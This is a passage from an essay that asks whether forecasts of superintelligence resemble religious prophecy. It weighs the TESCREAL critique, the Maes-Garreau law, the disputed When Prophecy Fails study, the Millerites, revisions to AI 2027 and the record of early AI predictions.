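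Geraci therefore compares the West with Japan. Followers of Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, see spiritual power in natural and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. In these examples, robots have a place in the present world, and people have no need to leave that world by becoming robots. If attitudes to robots vary with a country's religion, religion probably helps to shape them.

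The comparison between Japan and the United States is some evidence for Geraci's view, but the countries differ in many ways besides religion, and he admits that scholars know almost nothing about how religion affects robotics in countries such as India. The comparison also concerns how people welcome robots, not when they expect superintelligence. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, which did ask about dates, is evidence against his view, because respondents who had studied in Asia, where most people are not Christian, gave earlier dates than everyone else. But they had read much the same research as their colleagues, so Christianity could still have influenced them indirectly.

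According to Hughes, Enlightenment thinkers took the religious hope for a perfected body and society and proposed to achieve it through science. Francis Bacon's novel *New Atlantis* (1626) imagined scientists working on "the prolongation of life", and the Marquis de Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin thought that people would eventually conquer death. In the 1920s the Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal wrote about people choosing their own genes and linking their brains to machines.

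Oliver Krüger, a German scholar of religion, also describes mixed origins in his history *Virtual Immortality*, first published in German in 2004. He finds Christian ideas about the end of the world alongside Enlightenment ideas of progress, theories of evolution and the physics of entropy, and he avoids calling the result a religion. Mixed origins are more plausible than direct inheritance from Revelation, but they are weaker grounds for criticizing the forecasts. Hughes finds the same hopes at the margins of liberalism and socialism, which few people would dismiss as disguised Christianity.

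These histories also explain the wish for immortality better than they explain the forecasts. Neither Good's argument about a machine that designs machines nor Vinge's extrapolation from computer hardware has an obvious source in scripture.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres propose a different origin. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians were libertarian transhumanists who organized in California in the late 1980s. Rationalists are a community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the distant future.

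Gebru and Torres liken the "TESCREAL bundle", a group of ideologies, to a secular religion in which AGI brings either utopia or apocalypse. They also argue in a paper that the values behind the drive to build AGI come from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity through selective breeding. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Torres's Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces both AI's boosters and its "doomers" to the same ideologies.

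Some of the links are real. Hughes describes how the extropians eventually merged into the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded, and how believers in the Singularity later campaigned to take over its board. But overlapping membership does not show that all seven groups share the same beliefs. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that Gebru and Torres treat them as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalists' website LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Even Hughes, who compares the Singularity to religious millennialism, co-wrote an article that calls TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory.

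The philosopher Seth Lazar complained that the acronym ignores many other strands in the history of AI. This objection matters most for the forecasts because AI Impacts found its thousands of respondents through mainstream AI conferences, not through any of the seven movements. Gebru and Torres may be right that some of the most vocal people come from those movements, but that would not explain the researchers' answers.

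Even if one of these family trees is correct, that would not make the forecasts wrong. Arguing that it does commits the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. In 1931 the physicist and Catholic priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it resembled the creation story in Genesis, but in the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from a hot, dense beginning.

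The origin of a claim matters when nothing else supports it. Readers would have no reason to believe Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity if he had taken it from the Book of Revelation, but he calculated it from the price of computing, and they can check that calculation without knowing anything about his religious background.

### How much of the pattern fits?

In *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, whose *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) made him one of America's best-known writers on the end of the world. According to Cole-Turner, Lindsey took a saying of Jesus to mean that the end would come within a generation, or about forty years, of Israel's founding in 1948. The rapture would come first, followed by seven years of tribulation, a thousand years of peace under Christ, and then a new heaven and earth.

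Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs and puts the Singularity at the end of the fifth. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through all matter. Cole-Turner finds that both men expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

All three are also true of President Kennedy's plan to land on the Moon. NASA had less than a decade, went through the Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programmes in order, and announced each of them beforehand. Lindsey and Kurzweil resemble each other more closely in what they expect to happen to matter. Lindsey wrote that Christ would loosen the atoms of the galaxy and put them back together, and Kurzweil expects "dumb" matter to become intelligent, though few other AI forecasters say much about the fate of the galaxy.

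Cole-Turner also discusses Rick Warren, an evangelical pastor whose *The Purpose Driven Life* sold more than 30 million copies. Warren believes Christ will return but thinks it futile to speculate about exactly when. His belief in a coming transformation is religious even though he gives no date, so a date isn't what makes a forecast religious.

Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, examine how people talk about AI as well as what they predict. They call Altman, Musk, Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others a "new breed of prophets" who imitate the Hebrew prophets, intentionally or not. They compare Harari's warning that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" with Jeremiah's vision of heavens without light. They also note that Altman talks about what "we'll see" in the coming years, and that two Hebrew words for a prophet mean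 "seer". They grant that Altman's wording may sound commonplace, but argue that it matters who is speaking.

Lagerkvist and colleagues use a method that makes resemblances to prophecy easy to find. They chose their texts partly by searching for AI together with terms such as "apocalypse" and "end times", and they did not aim to cover everything that AI leaders say. When Harari denies being a prophet, they reply that the prophet Amos denied it too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as evidence of being one, the comparison cannot fail, and the resemblances they find show very little.

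Six features come up in most of these comparisons, and they fit some forecasters much better than others.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Forecasters who only give probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Yes, by 2045 | Yes for Yudkowsky; Bostrom's 2014 book gives no date | Partly; much of the probability lies decades away |
| Totality | Yes, the whole universe | Yes, the fate of all human life | Rarely |
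| Salvation or damnation | Salvation | Either for Bostrom, ruin for Yudkowsky | Both, each with a probability |
| Escape from death | Central | A hope that their argument does not need | Absent |
| An enlightened few | Partly; he co-founded a university to train future leaders | Strong in the early Singularity Institute | Weak |
| A call to act | Weak, since progress is inevitable | Strong | Absent |

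Yudkowsky is as specific as Kurzweil about how soon he expects his predictions to come true. In a 2024 interview quoted by Lagerkvist and colleagues, he said that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50", and might be two or ten. Unlike most preachers who predict the Second Coming, superforecasters give probabilities. Their dates for AGI are medians, so they also think it could easily come much later.

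Forecasts of this kind also rarely predict a complete transformation of life. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts compared AI's likely effect by 2040 to that of electricity. Electricity changed almost every home and industry, but people who lived through its arrival would have recognized the world afterward.

Of these forecasters, Kurzweil comes closest to the religious promise of escape from death. He wrote in 2005 that after the Singularity "our mortality will be in our own hands". Bostrom and Yudkowsky have also supported life extension, but their argument that a machine with badly chosen goals would be dangerous doesn't depend on it.

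The forecasts only partly resemble prophecy in what they say about salvation. In Lindsey's story, believers have already left the earth when the worst begins. Hughes sees a similar hope in enthusiasts who expect to be among the lucky people who merge with superintelligence. He also quotes Moravec's warning that humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" might lose their matter and energy to faster minds. But many forecasters expect ruin and no rescue. In Yudkowsky's prediction everyone dies, including the people who believed him. This difference matters because a reward for believers is one of the best reasons to suspect that a prediction comes from wishful thinking.

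Yudkowsky's warnings are closer to those of the older Hebrew prophets than to Revelation. Lagerkvist and colleagues explain that a prophet's presence gave people hope even when the message was doom, because it meant they might still avert the disaster. Yudkowsky, too, describes what will happen if people carry on as they are. But a doctor who warns a smoker about cancer does the same, so a conditional warning is weak evidence of anything religious.

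Hughes made his harshest comparison when he called the Singularity Institute the "messianic" version of the movement, because a small, "semi-monastic" group hoped to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect everyone from hostile ones. He considered this magical thinking. His description of the plan was fair at the time, but Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, so his own group would no longer have that role.

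Today the resemblance may be closer at the AI companies. When an employee says that an unreleased model has changed his mind, outsiders have to take his word for it, much as they would with a seer. Readers don't have to trust published measurements in this way. METR, for example, explains how it calculates a time horizon, so other researchers can look for mistakes.

The call to act is hard to use as a test of whether these forecasts resemble religious prophecy. Kurzweil argues that progress accelerated through wars and depressions, and Geraci likens this inevitability to a divine plan. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think the outcome depends on what people do, which resembles a religious sense of mission. Since religions have room for both attitudes, a critic could count either as a match. In 2012, Hughes was puzzled that so few people who feared an AI apocalypse had done more than give a couple of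 dollars to research on friendly AI. Perhaps most of them thought an apocalypse was only fairly likely.

Defenders of the forecasts reply that the Singularity involves no supernatural agent. Cole-Turner accepts this difference but warns against overstating it. Lindsey's God exists from the beginning, whereas Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears late in history, after people have built the technology that leads to it. Hughes quotes a longer list of differences from Wikipedia and presumes that a believer in the Singularity wrote it. The list includes the points that humans cause the event, that its outcome is uncertain, and that nobody takes revenge on unbelievers.

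But millennialism does not require belief in the supernatural, as Hughes (2008) had already argued in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*. Revolutionary socialism and fascism made the same kind of promise in the name of science, the people or the state. So the reply shows that the forecasts are not a religion in the ordinary sense, but they could still have the form of one.

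The lack of a supernatural agent matters more for whether the forecasts can be checked. As evidence, Lindsey argued that ancient prophecies about Jesus had come true in detail, so readers should trust the prophecies that remained. But this depended on his own interpretation of the texts, and nobody could measure how close God was to acting. Researchers can measure whether AI systems are completing longer tasks, and if that growth stopped for several years, forecasts that extend the trend would be hard to defend.

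The six features are not a reliable test for religion, because they also describe some beliefs that can be explained without it. Climate scientists, for example, warn of serious worldwide harm within decades, know far more about it than most people, and often call for action.

### Do people believe for the same reasons?

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper on AI risk, has asked whether people expect an AI-driven boom in economic growth because of the same causes that produce religious cults, or whether the expectation reflects secular scholarly opinion. If the causes are the same, the poor record of cults' predictions is a reason to distrust this one too. Otherwise, the resemblance to religion may be a coincidence.

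Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil feel alienated from the body because it limits what they can learn, and everything they have learned is lost when it dies. Moravec called this "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of dying. Geraci's evidence suggests that a wish to escape death helped make uploading attractive to both men, but it doesn't show that the wish produced Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which he could have reached without it.

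There is less evidence about their readers. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book of this kind, but people can read a book without believing it. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He concluded that these ideas have no bearing on the details of robotics research.

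Hughes reports that in a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine in ten respondents expected human progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. About two thirds were atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular. Most members therefore did not think of their hopes as religious, but atheists can fear death as much as anyone else, so the survey cannot show what motivated them.

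For some transhumanists, the reasons are probably the same. The Mormon Transhumanist Association has published its own list of parallels between Mormon prophecy and the Singularity. The association expects sudden change soon, new kinds of bodies and indefinitely long lives, and believes that human work can help bring them about. Its members can hold the same hopes on both religious and technological grounds.

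The surveys of AI researchers are better evidence on Shulman's question. The median respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which did not select people for their interest in the Singularity, gave the intelligence explosion argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Superforecasters, who became known for forecasting other subjects, expect AGI at about the same time as the AI experts do. Fear of death or loyalty to a movement seem unlikely to explain the answers of so many people with no known connection to such a movement.

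Secular opinion may still have absorbed some of the movement's ideas. Geraci quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who complained that books about the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the rapture in evangelical bookshops. The researchers also disagreed widely. As a group, they took the argument seriously enough to give it an even chance of being correct, but half of them thought it no more likely to be right than wrong.

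Researchers moved their forecast dates much earlier after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, as one would expect if they were responding to evidence. This does not clearly separate them from prophets, since Lindsey also responded to the news and thought in 1970 that current events were fitting the pattern he had predicted. Moving dates later after disappointing results would be more convincing evidence of a difference, especially if forecasters had said in advance which results would disappoint them.

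Forecasters can also use the comparison with prophecy to check their own judgment. The abstract of *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* describes biases common in millennial thinking, such as overestimating or underestimating catastrophic risks and becoming fatalistic about reducing them. It suggests that people who know about these biases can better separate sound estimates of risk from their "psycho-cultural baggage". For example, a forecaster who hopes never to die should check the calculation behind the 2045 forecast more carefully than one in which he has no stake.

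## Can hope, fear or self-interest explain the forecasts?

Debunking explanations are testable. If people forecast superintelligence because they hope to live forever, their predicted dates should tend to fall shortly before they would otherwise die. If they warn of extinction to sell AI, people with nothing to sell should be much less worried. And if they are unable to give up the belief, they should keep forecasting superintelligence as before when their predicted dates pass.

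### Just in time for the forecaster

According to the Maes-Garreau law, people who long for a technology predict that it will arrive just within their own lifetimes. The law is named after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. In the early 1990s Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to move their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. The years matched closely.

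In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, with funding from the Singularity Institute, tested the law on a broader set of predictions. Their database had 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. For 65 of these, they either knew the predictor's age or could tell that the predictor would be dead by the predicted date. Assuming that everyone would live to 80, Sotala found that 31 of the 65 predictions put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 put it later. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, the split was 19 to 27.

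Under the law, predicted dates should also fall near the end of the predictor's life. Sotala measured the gap between the predicted date and the predictor's expected death for 37 predictions. Only six of the dates (16%) were within five years of the expected death. Some people expected AI to arrive about 40 years before they would die, and others more than 50 years after.

These results count against the law as a general rule, but the test was rough. Armstrong had to turn vague statements into single years, and he used the midpoint when someone gave a range. A sample of 37 is also too small to rule out a modest tendency, and Armstrong allowed that people of about fifty might show one. A bigger problem is that he and Sotala included anyone who had given a date, whereas Maes had looked at people who wanted to upload their minds. Wishful dating could be common among those people and still not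 show up in the larger group.

Even if the predicted dates clustered near the end of the predictors' lives, that would not prove wishful thinking. More than a third of the dated predictions in the database put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Someone who says "twenty years" out of habit will name a date near the end of their life if they are 60, but not if they are 30. Checking whether older people give shorter times than younger ones would be more informative, because a habit of saying "twenty years" would not produce that pattern.

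Individual cases are hard to interpret. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he will be 81 in 2029, when he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence, and 97 in 2045, when he expects the Singularity. By Sotala's rule he will miss the Singularity by 17 years. But Kurzweil expects medicine to start extending lives long before then, so by his own reckoning he may live to see it. Moravec, born the same year, expected machines to rival human intelligence in 2050, when he would be about 102. Vinge, who died in 2024 aged 79, gave a range that ran from when he would be about 60 to when he would be about 86.

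The law cannot explain why somebody would give an early date for a machine they expect to kill them. Fear might explain it, since frightened people can overestimate how close a danger is, and some people may like to think they live at the decisive moment in history. But neither motive favours a particular year, so nobody can test them by comparing forecasters' dates with their ages.

### Does fear sell AI?

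In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that a machine that could end the world makes these men look even more brilliant. In his account, the companies also present technical progress as a law of nature, which discourages people from asking whether anyone should build the machine. Ball says the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, so he does not think they are simply lying. He complains that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, journalists assumed that the people who make AI must know best and hardly asked where their claims came from.

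The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put more weight on money in their book *The AI Con*. The religion scholar Russell Johnson quotes them in *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, a commentary for Religion News Service. They say that some people who sign warnings are sincere, but that for others, including Musk and Altman, the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power" and attract investment. Geraci had similarly argued that promises of robots and immortality bring robotics prestige and research money.

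Johnson's best example of danger as advertising is Amazon's Super Bowl commercial for its AI assistant, Alexa+. The actor Chris Hemsworth worries that the assistant will murder him, and the commercial shows it doing so in several ways. Amazon evidently did not expect this to put customers off. But the joke depends on viewers not believing the danger is real, and a company that persuaded them it was might sell fewer assistants.

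The writer Adam Becker, whom Johnson also quotes, argues that even sincere predictions of doom help the industry, because they support its promoters' claim that superintelligence is coming. He may be right, but this effect doesn't explain why anyone believes the predictions, or show that they are wrong. A doctor's warning of an epidemic may be correct even though it helps companies that make vaccines.

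Warnings about intelligent machines came before the AI industry, which counts against the idea that the industry invented the danger. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In the early 1960s Arthur C. Clarke published "Dial F for Frankenstein", a story in which the world's telephone network becomes conscious and wipes out humanity. Good, who had no AI company to promote, wrote in a 1965 paper that an ultraintelligent machine might make people redundant. In autobiographical notes from 1998, he suspected that "survival" in that paper's opening claim should be "extinction".

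Ball himself points out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Some of the founders of both companies already feared superintelligence and said they wanted to build it safely. To that extent, the fear helped to create the companies. This seriously weakens the claim that the industry made up the story, although early writers had interests too. Vinge sold novels about superhuman minds, and the Singularity Institute depended on donations from people who shared its worries.

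Several people have given up jobs or risked money to speak. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so he could talk more freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. People who do this are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong, and resigning can also bring fame and invitations to speak.

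Executives who warn of the danger but stay at their companies are harder to judge. Their warnings may suggest to investors that the company is building the most powerful technology in history, but may also give legislators a reason to ban it. A warning could also help a large company if it led to licensing rules that smaller rivals could not afford. Outsiders could test for self-interest by checking whether an executive gives investors and regulators the same account of the danger, and whether the company supports rules that would cost it more than its competitors.

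People who dismiss the danger also have interests. Shyam Sankar's employer, Palantir, sells AI software. Yann LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta and then founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models, so he stands to gain if language models turn out to be a dead end. Bender and Hanna are selling a book about hype, just as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are selling one about extinction. If having an interest discredited an opinion, we would have to dismiss almost everyone on both sides.

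Surveys of people with less at stake are more useful, but their results are mixed. Most of the academics whom AI Impacts surveyed had no AI company to promote, yet more than half gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which is difficult to explain as marketing. But specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Self-interest would produce such a gap, since specialists matter more if their subject does, but so would better knowledge or a tendency for worried people to choose this work. Surveying the same researchers before and after they joined or left AI companies would help to separate these explanations.

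### The flying saucers that never came

Critics who think that believers never give up their beliefs can cite a famous psychology study. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that extraterrestrials were guiding her hand to write messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

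On the night of the 20th, the group waited at Martin's house. Members had removed all the metal from their clothes and learned a password, "I left my hat at home". No saucer came. Early the next morning Martin received a new message, that the flood had been cancelled because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now telephoned the newspapers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group held on to its beliefs and started to seek converts. It explained this by what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. A person who has given up a job or a reputation for a belief can reduce the discomfort by persuading others to share it.

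The independent scholar Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, disputes nearly all of this using Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines from the period. The psychologists' argument depends on the group having made little effort to recruit before the prophecy failed. But in August, Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's two leading followers, had sent editors and publishers a letter announcing the flood. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that apparently none of them published it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*. On 18 December, before the prophecy had finally failed, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had already led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

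The psychologists also treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. The book describes this as part of a period with little recruitment. On 18 December, Martin talked for an hour and a half to a visiting Air Force sergeant, and the book cites his visit as an example of how hard the group was now trying to win converts.

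Kelly's most damaging evidence concerns Riecken, one of the researchers, whom Martin called "Brother Henry" and described as a favourite son of God. After the saucers failed to come, Riecken criticized Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said that he was losing faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he himself had given up too much to doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began writing the message that the flood had been called off. The best-known example of believers rescuing a failed prophecy therefore came after a researcher had pressed them to do it.

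The group broke up within weeks. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and within two years she was saying that nobody could know in advance when a disaster would happen. She later taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. They filled 24 volumes with her teachings, which include no defense of the prophecy or of the message that replaced it.

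In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* (2025), the historian Aaron Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but thinks Kelly's focus on recruitment is narrow. He notes that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and he doubts that flaws in one study do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. The article also presents Martin's recantation as less straightforward than Kelly suggests. This seems fair, since her claim that she never expected a physical rescue is closer to an excuse than to an admission of error. Kelly also found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted. His evidence of interference is strong, but he offers less support for his claim that the psychologists knew their conclusions were false.

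Kelly and Gulyas disagree partly about which belief should have been abandoned. Kelly counts only Martin's particular prophecy and its replacement, both of which disappeared. Gulyas counts the wider belief in contact with aliens, which survived. The same question arises for a forecaster who abandons a 2027 date for superintelligence but still expects it in the 2030s. How much the missed date should weaken the wider belief depends on whether both rest on the same evidence. Martin's wider belief rested heavily on her messages, so a false message was a good reason to distrust the others. But someone who expects superintelligence eventually because brains are physical systems has little reason to change their mind if a particular trend slows down.

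### Why some movements survive

In a companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that a failed prophecy usually ends the group. Scholars had often said the opposite. Dawson (1999), a widely cited review, concluded that many groups survive, though it warned against relying too much on Martin's group. Kelly blames survivorship bias, because groups that last for decades are easier to study than those that dissolve in a month and leave few traces. Some of the groups counted as survivors had in fact dissolved, including a Canadian group on Dawson's list that was already defunct according to his source.

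Both sides can find support in the history of the Millerites. William Miller, a Baptist preacher, read in the Book of Daniel that the sanctuary would be restored after 2,300 days. He took each day to mean a year, counted from 457 BC, and expected Christ to return in about 1843. Dunfield (2011) cites an estimate that he had between 50,000 and 100,000 followers by 1844. When Miller's deadlines passed, another preacher, Samuel Snow, settled on 22 October 1844. According to Christianity Today, most followers were completely disillusioned when that day passed too, and many became bitter towards Miller.

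A small minority concluded that the date had been right but that they had misunderstood the event. They believed Christ had entered a new part of a sanctuary in heaven, where nobody on earth could see him. This group grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. In *America's Advents*, Ryrie (2017) traces the Jehovah's Witnesses to the same failed movement. Most believers left after the failure, but the movement's successors are far larger than it ever was. Kelly's companion paper suggests they could recover because groups do better after a failure if their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible. Former Millerites could decide that Miller had misread the Bible and still believe in it, whereas Martin's followers had no authority to rely on other than Martin.

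When a predicted date passes without superintelligence, AI forecasters can also blame one calculation and keep relying on the data on computing power or METR's measurements. Their movement could therefore survive many missed dates, and its survival would be very weak evidence about whether superintelligence is coming. Survivorship bias can make the remaining forecasters look more stubborn than the original group was, because people who stop expecting superintelligence may just stop writing about it.

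### What AI forecasters do as their dates approach

Kurzweil has kept his dates, including his forecast for human-level machines, which he first gave in 1999. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that require each judge to question each candidate for two hours. Language models have already passed much shorter versions of the test, so it helps that the two men agreed on the details long before anybody knew how the models would perform. Keeping the same dates makes his forecasts easy to check, but it could also mean that he pays little attention to new evidence. If he loses the bet, his response in 2030 would be better evidence of this than anything he has done so far.

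Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. They found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later said it was "more like 75%". For example, they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best models that summer reached about 75%.

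In the story, a superhuman coder appears around March 2027, roughly 24 months after publication. At 65% to 75% of the story's pace, that would take 32 to 37 months, which puts the event between the end of 2027 and the spring of 2028. This estimate is rough because the pace is an average over very different measures, and the later parts of the story depend on AI speeding up research much more than it did in 2025. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, but they had published them beforehand, so critics can grade them again.

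The group has moved its median forecasts in both directions. At the end of 2025 it published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In 2026 it moved its dates earlier, citing faster growth in time horizons.

On Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts from anyone who enters them, the median dates for general AI moved earlier for several years, then moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though companies released many impressive new models in that period. This shift is hard to explain if forecasters simply get carried away by new models.

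A forecaster's median can move later simply because time has passed without AGI, and not because the forecaster is disappointed or making excuses. The forecaster in the earlier example, whose median was 2029, gave 10% to the years before 2027, 15% to 2027, 13% to 2028 and 12% to 2029. Suppose each of the next several years gets 5%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the first 25 percentage points are gone and 75 remain, so the new median is the year in which the running total from 2028 passes 37.5. That total reaches 35 at the end of 2031 and passes 37.5 in 2032. The median has moved three years later, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive by the end of 2027.

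It is therefore better to track the probability someone gives to a fixed question, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035. A forecaster who expects to lower that probability next year should lower it now, so a good forecaster's changes should be hard to predict. Someone who lowers it every year for ten years has probably been too optimistic all along. Median arrival dates that move later and then earlier suggest less bias, though a forecaster who overreacts to each new result would produce the same pattern.

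Giving a reason for changing the date isn't enough. The Millerites had a fairly good reason for moving from 1843 to 1844, because there is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so 2,300 full years from 457 BC end in 1844. Leland Jensen, the leader of a Baha'i sect, had many occasions to give reasons, since he set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995, according to the sociologist Robert Balch and his colleagues.

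A revision deserves more trust if the reason for it could have moved the date the other way. In 2026, the *AI 2027* dates moved earlier because of measurements that would have moved them later if time horizons had stalled. No observation would have led Jensen to postpone Armageddon by a century. The new forecast should also be at least as easy to check as the old one. The early Adventists replaced a visible event with an invisible one, and an AI forecaster would do much the same by loosening the definition of AGI and announcing that it had arrived on time. The old prediction should also stay public. Kokotajlo and his colleagues left the original story online and published its errors, whereas Martin left her prediction out of her later teachings.

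By these standards *AI 2027* has done well so far, but its hardest predictions have yet to be tested, because the ones its authors have graded were about the year it was published. They could make their later revisions easier to judge by saying now which results would lead them to give up on a rapid intelligence explosion rather than delay it. Sceptics could do the same, since they can also explain away a failed prediction. For example, someone might say that a machine would need real understanding to write working software, then decide after a machine writes it that software needs no understanding.

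## How accurate have past forecasts about AI been?

Critics of AI forecasts often begin with Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the claim to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his essays, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960. No machine could do all human work by 1980 or 1985.

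Luke Muehlhauser studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds work on risks from AI, and read many of them in their original context. Simon's forecast is less extreme in context than when quoted alone. He expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, because employers would give machines the work at which they had the greatest relative advantage. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI, which must be cheaper than people as well as better. But Simon still said that machines would be able to do all the jobs people kept. The prediction failed on either reading. In a 1957 talk, Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

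Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may not have made his most quoted prediction. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described demonstrations that the robot's builders said Darrach had never seen. Safer evidence is Minsky's own published statement from 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

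I. J. Good pushed his forecasts back as the dates approached. In 1962 he guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but even then many researchers did not share the optimism. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. The median estimate therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, well after Simon's date. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have been less motivated to write about it.

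The optimists also failed to persuade some people who heard them in person. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "How long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was also cautious. In 1963 he correctly predicted that work on simulated networks of neurons would be important in the long run but would produce nothing spectacular for ten or twenty years.

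After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon, although the field is famous for predicting it too early. In the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser checked, only three published between 1971 and 1992 gave a date for human-level AI. Investors became excited again in the 1980s, but mainly about "expert systems", programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their colleagues against overselling.

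### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, using the same database as for the Maes-Garreau law. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, including 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave probabilities, Armstrong used the year by which they put the chance at 50%. If a forecaster dated only a weaker or a superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

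Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from both non-expert and failed predictions.

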